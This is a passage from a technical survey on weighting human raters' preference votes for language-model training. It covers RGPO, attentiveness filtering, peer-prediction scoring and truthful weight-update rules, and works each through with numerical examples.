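*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adds Dawid–Skene to DPO. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses the resulting reliability estimates in two places.

RGPO first runs EM with three possible labels, one of which is a tie, and takes the most probable label as the truth. If that label is a tie, it drops the comparison from training. Each rater's reliability score is their accuracy averaged over the three labels, which is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix.

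RGPO then scales the DPO loss on each remaining comparison by how strongly reliable raters agree. It sets aside the tie votes, weights each other vote by the rater's reliability score, and computes the weighted share $P$ behind one of the two answers. The agreement score and the resulting multiplier are

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \text{multiplier}=\tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

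where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the multiplier rises with agreement. Take five equally reliable raters and $\lambda=1$. A unanimous vote has $s=1$ and a multiplier of 0.88. A 3–2 vote has $s=0.03$ and a multiplier of 0.51. The multiplier never falls below 0.5, so a bitterly disputed comparison that survives the first stage still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on judgments of helpfulness from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 with recorded disagreements has 11,824. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, each with and without RGPO, and measured win rates on two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and lowered the other four, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant.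 The largest came with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. One model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it had before any of this training.

The results for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref help to show which parts of the method matter:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
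| DPO, all raters equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without loss scaling | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the estimated labels. But those labels also remove many more comparisons as ties. The share of ties rises from 12% under equal weighting to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Dropping the comparisons that raters felt least sure about achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard, but much less of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding disputed pairs, regardless of who judged them.

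HelpSteer2 strengthens that suspicion because it doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used a judgment's position in each record as a stand-in for the person, so their "rater 3" could be many people. They argue that scoring patterns differ systematically between positions and that the gains show the positions carry useful information. But an improvement on this dataset is weak evidence that tracking individual people's accuracy helps. The reliability scores for the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, so when RGPO scales the loss, the most reliable position's vote counts only about 1.5 times as much as the least reliable one's.

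### Using two unequal models to find attentive users

Dawid–Skene needs several votes on the same comparison, but ordinary chatbot users almost never judge the same one. The company also can't insert test questions, because users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests generating the two answers with models of unequal strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will choose it half the time.

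Let $\mu$ be the rate at which fully attentive people prefer the stronger model, and let $\eta_j$ be user $j$'s attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The probability that this user picks the stronger model is

$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

A fully attentive user picks the stronger model with probability $\mu=0.74$, or about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a user choosing at random picks it about 25 times, give or take 3 or 4 in each case. An EM algorithm first estimates how attentiveness varies across the population, then how attentive each user is likely to be. The company keeps the data from users with high estimated attentiveness.

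Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model generated the attentive choices, and the inattentive choices were random. They ranked the users by estimated attentiveness and trained a model with DPO on data from the top 80%. Keeping only these users raised the model's win rate against the untrained model from 63% to 67% and from 58% to 64% in two tests on prompts from one dataset. On another dataset, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%.

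The gap between the two models matters a great deal:

| Models writing the answers | $\mu$ | No filter | Filter on estimated attentiveness | Filter on true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly, so the filter can't tell them apart. A very large gap in quality makes attentive users easy to identify, but the rejected answers are then too poor to teach the model much.

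The simulated users followed the same model of behavior that the algorithm assumes, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover attentiveness when the assumption holds, but not that real users behave this way. The algorithm would rate as inattentive a user who reads carefully but prefers the smaller model's style.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Reversing every true label in the worked example and changing the accuracies from 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4 leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the likelihood whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. EM starts from the majority's answers, which leads it to the solution in which raters are mostly right. This is sensible only if raters do better than chance on the whole.

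Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters. With three reliable raters and one who voted the wrong way, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three bad ones, it failed in all 200, learning to reward the opposite of what it should and trusting the wrong raters. A few known answers can fix this. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, where raters had an average accuracy of one third, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when it started by trusting everyone and 90% when it started with each rater's accuracy on five known pairs. Without known answers, these methods cannot distinguish a saboteur from a rater whose honest tastes are the opposite of the majority's, and they may invert the honest rater's votes.

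Ten votes are too few to estimate a rater's accuracy well, even if the true labels are known. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.7 has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more right. An estimate of 0.9 gives a log-odds weight of 2.20 instead of the correct 0.85. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found a tail of raters with very low reliability scores and traced it mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons.

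A prior belief about raters reduces the problem. If the system starts every rater with seven imaginary correct votes and three incorrect ones, a rater who gets nine out of ten real votes right has an estimated accuracy of 16/20, or 0.8, and a weight of 1.39. The imaginary votes matter less as real ones accumulate.

**Shared errors.** Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and all choose the first answer. If they err independently, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If they always vote alike because all three pick the longer answer, the odds are only 4 to 1. Dawid–Skene assumes independent errors, so it would use 64 to 1, and it would also raise the three raters' estimated accuracies because they agree so often. With enough such raters, the inferred "true label" is just which answer is longer. Raters can also coordinate their votes on purpose, which is a concern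 when their weight or pay depends on these estimates.

Real raters' mistakes follow patterns. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected 2,680 labels from 67 people and found that they confused particular kinds of image with each other. Simulations in which raters made uniformly random errors underestimated how many labels a project would need. Some extensions of Dawid–Skene allow for correlated raters, but Liao and colleagues note that no method for inferring true labels is clearly best.

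**Reliability and difficulty.** In Cai and Li's formula, a user with full attention and $\mu=0.6$ picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and $\mu=1.0$. Because the rates are the same, collecting more votes can't distinguish the two cases, and statisticians call attentiveness and $\mu$ *unidentifiable*. Cai and Li avoid the problem by assuming that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. But a user who mostly asks questions that both models answer well has a lower $\mu$ than other users, and will seem inattentive under this assumption.

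Dawid–Skene also doesn't separate reliability from difficulty, because it applies the same error rates to every comparison a rater judges. Raters given harder comparisons therefore get lower weights, as they do under squared error. Suppose two equally skilled raters are right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 65% on hard ones. If one gets only easy pairs and the other only hard ones, their weights would be about 2.94 and 0.62, even if the model recovered every true label. Huang and colleagues maintain that estimating labels and reliability together protects raters who judge ambiguous comparisons. Joint estimation may reduce the penalty, since disagreeing with an uncertain label lowers a rater's estimated reliability less, but the model still doesn't represent difficulty. Assigning pairs to raters at random addresses the problem more directly.

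Rewards and noise parameters are also hard to separate. Doubling every $\beta_k$ and halving every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the largest $\beta_k$ to 1. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data then determine everything except the direction of the scores and a constant added to all of them, if chains of shared comparisons link all the raters and items. Their theorem doesn't apply when each comparison has only one rater. A shared reward model still connects the raters, since learning from one person's votes changes its predictions for another's, but this doesn't guarantee that the estimates are unique.

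### Updating the estimates as votes arrive

The simplest way to use each round's new votes is to rerun EM on all the votes so far, starting from the previous round's estimates. A new vote can then change the weight of a rater who didn't take part in that round, because it alters the probable labels of old comparisons or the estimated reliability of people who once agreed with that rater.

Chen and colleagues describe a cheaper method for Crowd-BT that updates only the rater and the two items involved. It keeps a mean $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$ for each item's score. For each rater it keeps two numbers, $c_k$ and $d_k$, that act like counts of right and wrong votes, so the estimated reliability is $c_k/(c_k+d_k)$. When rater $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$, the mean score of $i$ changes to

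$$m_i+v_i\left(\frac{c_k e^{m_i}}{c_k e^{m_i}+d_k e^{m_j}}-\frac{e^{m_i}}{e^{m_i}+e^{m_j}}\right)$$

and the score of $j$ moves the other way. If the two items start with equal scores and a variance of 1, the change is simply the rater's estimated reliability minus one half. A vote from a rater at 0.9 raises the preferred item by 0.4, a vote from a rater at 0.5 does nothing, and a vote from a rater at 0.2 lowers it by 0.3.

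The vote also changes the rater's own estimated reliability. For a rater with $c_k=9$ and $d_k=1$, the estimate starts at 0.900. It rises to 0.907 if the current scores give the chosen answer an 80% chance of being better, stays the same if they give it a 50% chance, and falls to 0.881 if they give it a 20% chance. On the reading-difficulty data, this quick method ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.8% for fitting the full model.

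The same running estimates can help a developer decide whom to ask next. The developer should collect some votes on uncertain pairs, where a vote reveals the most about the answers, and some on pairs with a fairly certain answer, where it reveals the most about the rater. When Chen and colleagues' simulation gave no value to learning about raters, accuracy rose quickly and then declined, because the system kept sending work to bad raters it had never checked.

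Liao and colleagues build on an online form of Dawid–Skene that replaces the fixed share $\pi_t$ with a prediction from a model trained on the labels so far, so each image has its own starting probabilities. With this and other improvements, they labeled 125,689 images at 80% accuracy using 0.35 human votes per image, about one-seventh as many as online Dawid–Skene needed without a trained model. In preference learning, a reward model trained on the raters' earlier votes could supply the starting probabilities.

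## When agreement with other raters earns weight

Estimating raters' reliability from their agreement with each other is sensible if everyone votes honestly. But raters who know that these estimates set their weight can increase it by voting the way they expect the others to vote.

### A vote against one's own belief

Hao and Duan prove this with an example in the appendix to their 2026 paper. To illustrate with numbers, suppose five raters vote on one comparison. The system assumes that each rater is right 70% of the time and that the two answers are equally likely to be better. Four raters vote for the first answer. The fifth thinks there is a 20% chance that the first answer is better.

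If the fifth rater also votes for the first answer, the system puts the odds in its favor at (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If the fifth rater votes for the second answer, one vote on each side cancels and the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. The rater's credit is the probability that the system assigns to the answer they chose:

| Fifth rater's vote | Probability that the first answer is better | Credit |
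|---|---|---|
| First | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Second | 0.927 | 0.073 |

If the system starts every rater with seven imaginary correct votes and three incorrect ones, the fifth rater's estimated accuracy becomes 0.73 after agreeing and 0.64 after dissenting. The rater's belief has no effect on either number. Hao and Duan model an honest rater as one who votes for the first answer with a probability equal to their belief, here 20%. This rater's expected credit is 0.26. A rater who votes for the answer they think is better gets 0.07. Either rater would get more credit by voting for the first answer.

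The example covers a single comparison in which the fifth rater knows that the other four agree, and that knowledge matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the fifth rater can't see the other votes and expects each of the others to be right 70% of the time, independently. If the fifth rater is 80% sure that the second answer is better, they will expect most of the others to choose it too. The fifth rater's expected credit is then 0.74 for voting honestly and 0.49 for voting the other way.

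Voting honestly therefore helps raters gain weight when they expect others to see what they see, but not when they expect to be outnumbered, perhaps because their taste is unusual or because they have spotted an error that most people will miss. Developers often most need the honest votes of raters in this second group. The vote that gains a rater the most weight is again a forecast of the reference signal, which here is the majority's vote.

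The same appendix shows that the estimates can be badly wrong when the majority is mistaken. If one rater is always right and two are always wrong, a plain average has a squared error of 0.44 per round, but EM can converge to the majority's answers, which raises the error to 1.

### Turning a report into a prediction

*Peer prediction* is the study of how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the original method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), for settings such as product reviews. In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers are satisfied with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the review site pays for agreement, the dissatisfied buyer does better by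 claiming to be satisfied.

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each review as evidence about what another buyer will report. The buyer only has to say whether they were satisfied. The site then calculates the chance that the other buyer will report satisfaction, which is 0.54 after a bad review and 0.71 after a good one, and scores that forecast against the other buyer's report using a proper loss. Under squared error, the dissatisfied buyer's expected penalty is 0.249 for an honest review and 0.280 for a false one.

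The method depends on a link between one person's experience and another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to reward honest grading that failed because it had no such link. It scored graders using a quantity that was independent of what they had observed, so grading honestly could earn no more than giving the same grade every time.

The site also needs to know the figures of 50%, 85% and 45% in advance, and buyers must believe them too. Even then, honesty is only one *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that it is each buyer's best choice if everyone else is honest. Another is for all buyers to claim to be satisfied every time. Each then incurs a penalty of 0.083, compared with an average of 0.22 when all are honest, and nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth.

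This problem is hard to avoid with a single question. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two people each answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, any method that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later modification makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the designer must still know the prior probabilities in full.

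### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the designer to know those probabilities. It asks each rater two questions: which answer do you prefer, and what share of raters will prefer each one? Raters earn points for predicting the shares accurately, and also for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than raters predicted. The points for the choice are

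$$\log\frac{\text{actual share choosing the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but the average prediction was 20%. Choosing the shorter answer earns log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for the longer answer was 80%, choosing it earns log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority's answer earns more because it was surprisingly common.

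This rule rewards honesty because a rater's own taste is evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers the shorter answer has more reason than others to think it is popular, so they should expect the share of raters who prefer it to exceed the average prediction.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the guarantee requires the number of raters on each question to grow without limit, but a comparison in preference data may have only one vote. A later version works with small groups, but everyone can earn its maximum reward by giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions makes the interface cumbersome and that people reason poorly about probabilities.

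### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Most raters judge many comparisons, which allows a simpler correction. Dasgupta and Ghosh reward two raters for agreeing on the same comparison, then subtract how often their votes match on different comparisons. Matches on different comparisons can't come from judging the same answers, so they show how much agreement to expect from voting habits alone.

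In an example adapted from Shnayder and colleagues, rater 1 judges comparisons 1 and 2, and rater 2 judges comparisons 2, 3 and 4. The chance term is the share of rater 2's votes on comparisons 3 and 4 that match rater 1's vote on comparison 1.

| Behavior | Rater 1 on comparison 1 | Both on comparison 2 | Rater 2 on comparisons 3 and 4 | Agreement on comparison 2 | Chance term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
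| Both judge carefully | Second | First, first | Second, first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always vote "first" | First | First, first | First, first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only rater 1 always votes "first" | First | First, first | Second, first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both raters always vote "first", they agree perfectly but earn nothing. In the last row, rater 1 earns 0.5 purely by luck, without reading anything.

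Suppose two careful raters both vote "first" on 40% of shared comparisons, both vote "second" on 30% and disagree on the rest. Each votes "first" 55% of the time, so on unrelated comparisons their votes would match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. Their average score is the difference between the two agreement rates, 0.7 − 0.505 = 0.195. If rater 1 instead always votes "first" because it is the most common label, they match rater 2 on 55% of both shared and unrelated comparisons, so the average score is 0. A rater who votes by tossing a coin also averages 0, whatever the coin's bias.

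The correction doesn't stop a rater from predicting the majority's verdict on each comparison. Suppose both labels are equally common, so chance agreement is 50%, and a minority rater's honest votes match the others' on 40% of comparisons. Voting honestly earns this rater −0.1 per comparison, while clicking at random earns 0. Guessing what the others will say, and being right nine times in ten, earns 0.4.

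Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this case by assuming that each comparison has a true label and that every rater who makes an effort does better than chance. Let the two raters' accuracies be $a$ and $b$, and let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons in which the first answer is better. If their errors are independent, the expected score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

With $\pi=0.5$ and a peer who is right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time averages a score of 0.24, and one who is right 60% of the time averages 0.06. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, as long as raters can't tell the comparisons apart in advance, working carefully and voting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher average score.

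Raters often have more than two options, which may include "slightly better" and "much better". If one rater often votes "slightly better" on a comparison where another votes "much better", raters can match each other more often by voting "much better" whenever they mean either one. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement score removes this incentive by counting any two votes as a match if they occur together more often than by chance.

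They examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work. The simpler score is safe when each grade from one student makes every different grade from another less likely. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. However, *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that Correlated Agreement strictly rewards the truth only if no two options have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. If "slightly better" and "much better" have the same pattern, a rater can swap them without lowering their score.

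### When the score sets a weight

Peer-prediction papers usually treat the score as a payment, but the reward doesn't have to be money. Miller and colleagues mention Slashdot, a news site where users with enough points could rate other people's posts. The proofs require the reward's value to the rater to rise linearly with the score. When the reward is weight in the next round, a developer can meet that condition by multiplying the current weight by 1 plus a small constant times the score.

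Many natural weighting rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer drops any rater with a negative score, and each score uses one shared comparison and one unrelated pair of votes. If the first answer is better in 95% of comparisons and all raters can judge with 80% accuracy, an honest rater has a 21% chance of being dropped. A rater who always votes "first" has only an 18% chance, even though their expected score is lower (0, compared with 0.034 for the honest rater).

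Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stronger guarantee, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They find that no existing peer-prediction method naturally provides it without strong assumptions. Log-odds weights and weight shares make reward a nonlinear function of score, so developers can't assume that the usual proofs apply to them.

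A score that gives raters the right incentive can still be a poor measure of whom to trust, because it also depends on the peer's accuracy. By the formula above, a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 averages only 0.08 when paired with someone at 0.6, while a rater at 0.7 averages 0.16 when paired with someone at 0.9. Pairing raters at random over many comparisons corrects the ranking, but the scores still aren't ideal weights. A rater at 0.9 would score 4 times as high as one at 0.6, but should get 5.4 times the weight under log-odds weighting. Dasgupta and Ghosh leave how to combine the votes to other work.

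*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses peer-prediction scores to identify the better forecasters and gives them more influence on the combined forecast. It applies the scores to forecasts that people had already made, so it tests whether the scores can identify skilled forecasters, but not how people behave once the scores determine their influence.

Raters may not behave as the theory assumes. Shnayder and colleagues assume that raters care about their reports only because of the payment, which excludes a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business. But a rater who values weight may well value it as a way to influence the model being trained. Hao and Duan add that peer-prediction methods address one-time decisions and don't guarantee that regret per round will shrink.

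### Uses in training language models

Recent work has begun to apply peer prediction to preference data. Raters sometimes rank several answers instead of choosing between two, and must then reduce everything they noticed to an order. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, argue that earlier methods give raters no incentive to do this truthfully. Their score compares a rater's ranking with that of one randomly chosen peer using *Kendall's tau*, which takes the number of pairs that both rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If two raters rank four answers identically except for swapping the last two, they agree on five of the six pairs and the score is 0.67. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, the score was more sensitive than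 the alternatives. Language-model training is part of the motivation, but sushi preferences are weak evidence of how people judge chatbot answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score the answers of language models themselves, then builds DPO training pairs from the scores. The paper identifies the assumption that all participants share the same prior beliefs as the biggest obstacle to practical use, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. Neither paper tests a system in which human raters' scores determine their weight in later rounds.

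### What agreement still can't reveal

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, blind voting averages zero but remains an equilibrium, because a lone careful rater among blind ones also averages zero. They show that adding a few trusted raters eliminates this equilibrium. If a rater has a 5% chance of being paired with a trusted peer, and both have an accuracy of 0.8, careful work earns an average of 0.009 per comparison when everyone else votes blindly. That is more than blind voting earns, but too little to justify the effort of reading two answers. A developer who pays raters money can multiply the reward until it covers the effort. A developer who offers only weight has less room to increase the reward, because large adjustments would make the weights fluctuate with luck.

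It is uncertain how often real people settle on blind agreement. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment with compelling evidence that it is a problem and another in which it didn't appear to be one. The second experiment offered raters many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

Even after chance agreement is subtracted, raters can earn weight for errors they share. When both labels are equally common, two raters who judge quality with 80% accuracy average a score of 0.18. If both simply choose the longer answer, they always agree on shared comparisons and match half the time on unrelated ones, so they average 0.5 with less work. Raters can do the same with any visible feature that varies between comparisons, such as by voting "first" on coding prompts and "second" on everything else.

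Shnayder and colleagues show that raters have no reason to switch to another signal if the intended one produces a higher expected score than any alternative, but an alternative such as length can easily violate that condition. They cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which still requires some known answers. In two preference datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. If many raters lean the same way for reasons unrelated to the answers' quality, an agreement score can count that lean as shared information.

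**Each rater needs enough comparisons.** The multi-task score can technically work with two raters and three comparisons, but a score from so few votes is mostly noise. For two raters with an accuracy of 0.8, a single score averages 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.68. If every score uses fresh comparisons, it takes about 58 scores for the expected total to be two standard deviations above zero, which is the average for blind voting. Averaging the chance term over many unrelated comparisons reduces the noise.

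Correlated Agreement needs even more data when the developer doesn't know which votes tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues estimate these patterns on one half of the comparisons and use them to score the other half, so that raters' votes can't change the rule that scores them. The number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of options, so five options require about 16 times as many comparisons as two.

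## The weight update that makes honest reports pay

A poorly designed weight update can reward exaggeration even when the reference signal is perfect. Hao and Duan's threshold rule gives full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome and half weight to those up to 0.5 away. Under this rule, a rater who believes the probability of a positive outcome is 0.6 doubles their expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

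The same incentive applies at every belief above 0.5. A report of 0.8 or more has an expected weight equal to the belief, while a report between 0.5 and 0.8 has half that. Raters who understand the rule will never send a report between 0.2 and 0.8 unless they are exactly undecided, so the developer gets votes instead of the probabilities it asked for.

### The squared-error update

Hao and Duan's own rule shrinks a weight smoothly as the reports get worse:

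$$\text{new weight}=\text{old weight}\times\left(1-\alpha\times\text{mean squared error}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the mean covers all the comparisons in the round. Suppose a rater with a weight of 1 reports 0.9 and 0.4 on two comparisons, and the signals are 1 and 0. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.085. With a step size of 0.3, the new weight is 0.9745. The weight never increases, and it stays the same if every report in the round matches its signal exactly.

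The proof that honesty pays uses the formula for expected squared error from earlier. Let $q_j$ be the rater's belief that the signal for comparison $j$ will be 1, and let $r_j$ be the report. With $m$ comparisons in the round,

$$E[\text{new weight}]=\text{old weight}\times\left[1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big((r_j-q_j)^2+q_j(1-q_j)\Big)\right]$$

As before, the reports affect only the terms $(r_j-q_j)^2$, so the honest report is best on every comparison. The step size changes the penalty for a dishonest report but not which report is best.

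After several rounds, a rater's weight is the product of the factors from each round. If the rater treats the rounds as independent, the expected product equals the product of the expected factors. A step size below 1 keeps every factor positive, so raising one factor raises the product. Honest reports therefore maximize the expected weight in every later round and the expected total over all rounds, which is what Hao and Duan assume raters want to maximize. The argument doesn't cover raters who think the rounds are dependent. A rater who thinks one outcome would make later comparisons easier has a slight reason to lean toward that outcome in the report.

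With a step size of 0.3, a rater who judges one comparison per round and holds a belief of 0.8 keeps an average of 95.2% of their weight each round by reporting 0.8, and 94.0% by reporting 1.0. After 20 rounds, the expected weights are 0.37 and 0.29. Small exaggerations reduce the weight much less, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and the belief. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers the rater's expected weight by only 0.3% in a round.

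Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already proved the one-comparison version in 2017. They studied every rule that multiplies an adviser's old weight by a positive factor depending only on the report and the outcome. Honest reporting maximizes the expected new weight exactly when that factor is a *proper scoring rule*, which is a proper loss with its sign reversed so that higher is better. One minus a multiple of the squared error qualifies. (The formula in their corollary squares the wrong bracket, but the proof uses the right one.) Hao and Duan average over a round's comparisons, add up the weights over many rounds and apply the rule to language-model training.

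A factor based on absolute error can reward dishonest reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe two advisers who believe an event has a 0.49 and a 1.0 chance of happening. Their honest reports average about 0.75, which clearly favors the event. Under absolute error, the first adviser does best to report 0, so the system receives a 0 and a 1 and has to break a tie. The polling site FiveThirtyEight, their main example, was then rating pollsters primarily by absolute error.

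They also prove that a rule that is truthful for one adviser is truthful for a group trying to maximize its total expected weight. The proof calculates each member's expected weight from that member's own belief, which leaves out a simple form of collusion. Suppose two raters believe 0.4 and 0.8 and agree to both report 0.6. Their combined squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32 if the signal is 1, and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it is 0. With starting weights of 1 and a step size of 0.3, the pair gains 0.024 in total weight either way. If their weights are equal, the training label doesn't change. But their records become identical, so the developer can no longer learn which rater was the better judge.

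### Why the exponential rule rewards exaggeration

Hedge, a standard rule in online learning, multiplies each weight by an exponential factor:

$$\text{new weight}=\text{old weight}\times e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ acts as the step size. When $\eta$ times the loss is small, the factor is close to one minus that product, so the two rules change the weights almost identically. But Hao and Duan prove that Hedge is not truthful, even with squared error as the loss and raters who want only a large weight. Any rater whose belief is not 0, 0.5 or 1 can gain by reporting a value farther from 0.5 than that belief.

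This happens because the exponential curve flattens as the loss grows. At a learning rate of 1, an increase in the loss from 0 to 0.2 removes 0.18 of the weight, but an increase from 0.8 to 1.0 removes only 0.08. A rater who thinks the signal will probably be 1 can therefore accept a larger loss if it isn't, since extra loss reduces the weight less there, in exchange for a smaller loss if it is.

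The best report has a simple formula. For one comparison and a starting weight of 1, the expected new weight is

$$q\,e^{-\eta(1-r)^2}+(1-q)\,e^{-\eta r^2}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $r$ to zero and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\eta(2r-1)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the report, and the first term on the right is the log-odds of the belief. The last term pushes the report further from 0.5, in proportion to the learning rate. For a rater who believes 0.8, the results are:

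| Learning rate | Best report | Gain in expected weight over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.000001 |

At low learning rates the shift is approximately $\eta\,q(1-q)(2q-1)$. It is largest in magnitude for beliefs near 0.79 and 0.21, so a belief of 0.8 is close to the worst case.

How much this matters depends on the learning rate the developer would use. Hao and Duan's recommended step size for 5 raters and 100 rounds is about 0.12. Under Hedge at that rate, a rater whose belief is 0.8 would have an incentive to report 0.812, a smaller change than most people could make deliberately. Their result is correct, but it is a good reason to avoid Hedge only when the learning rate is high.

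Which update rule is truthful also depends on how raters value changes in their weight. Hao and Duan point out that their guarantee holds if raters value any increasing function of their expected total weight, but is hard to extend when the value depends on how the weight varies. Suppose a rater cares about the logarithm of next round's weight, so that falling from 1 to 0.5 is as bad as falling from 0.5 to 0.25. Under the squared-error update with a step size of 0.3, this rater does best to report a belief of 0.8 as 0.77, to lose less weight if the signal turns out to be 0. Under Hedge, the same rater does best to report exactly 0.8, because Hedge subtracts a multiple of the loss from the logarithm of the weight.

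### Weight and weight share

Every rater's weight shrinks over time under Hao and Duan's rule, including the best rater's. Suppose one rater's weight falls from 1 to 0.6 while the weights of four others each fall from 1 to 0.2. The first rater's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 43%, so they have more influence on the training labels. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that advisers want a larger share of the total weight rather than a larger weight.

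The right assumption depends on how the developer uses the weights, which Hao and Duan describe as determining either influence or payment. If the developer pays raters a fixed amount per unit of weight, raters care about the weight itself, and the proof above applies. If the reward is influence, they care about their share of the total weight.

For weight share, the squared-error update is not truthful. Freeman and colleagues show this with a rater who believes 0.5 while everyone else reports 0. Take three raters with weights of 1 and a step size of 0.3:

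| First rater's report | Signal | First rater's weight | Other two raters' total | First rater's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.925 | 1.4 | 0.3978 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.925 | 2.0 | 0.3162 |
| 0.523 | 1 | 0.932 | 1.4 | 0.3996 |
| 0.523 | 0 | 0.918 | 2.0 | 0.3146 |

The honest report gives an expected share of 0.35704. The best report is about 0.523, which gives 0.35709, a gain of 0.00004.

The incentive comes from the other raters' losses. If the signal is 1, the other two are completely wrong and their combined weight falls to 1.4. The first rater's share then grows at a rate of 0.26 per unit of added weight, compared with 0.23 if the signal is 0 and the others keep all their weight. The first rater therefore cares a little more about doing well when the others do badly. This pulls the rater slightly away from the majority, whereas scoring raters by their agreement can draw them toward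 it.

A gain of 0.00004 is too small to motivate anyone, but that example has only three raters, and the gain can be larger with more. With 100 raters, 99 of whom report 0, the best report for someone who believes 0.5 rises to about 0.586, and the rater's expected share grows by 0.24%. This incentive is still modest, and it depends on the other raters nearly all agreeing. With only one other rater in the example, the best report instead falls below 0.5, to about 0.496, because the first rater then holds more than half of the total weight when the signal is 1, and extra weight adds less to a share that is already large.

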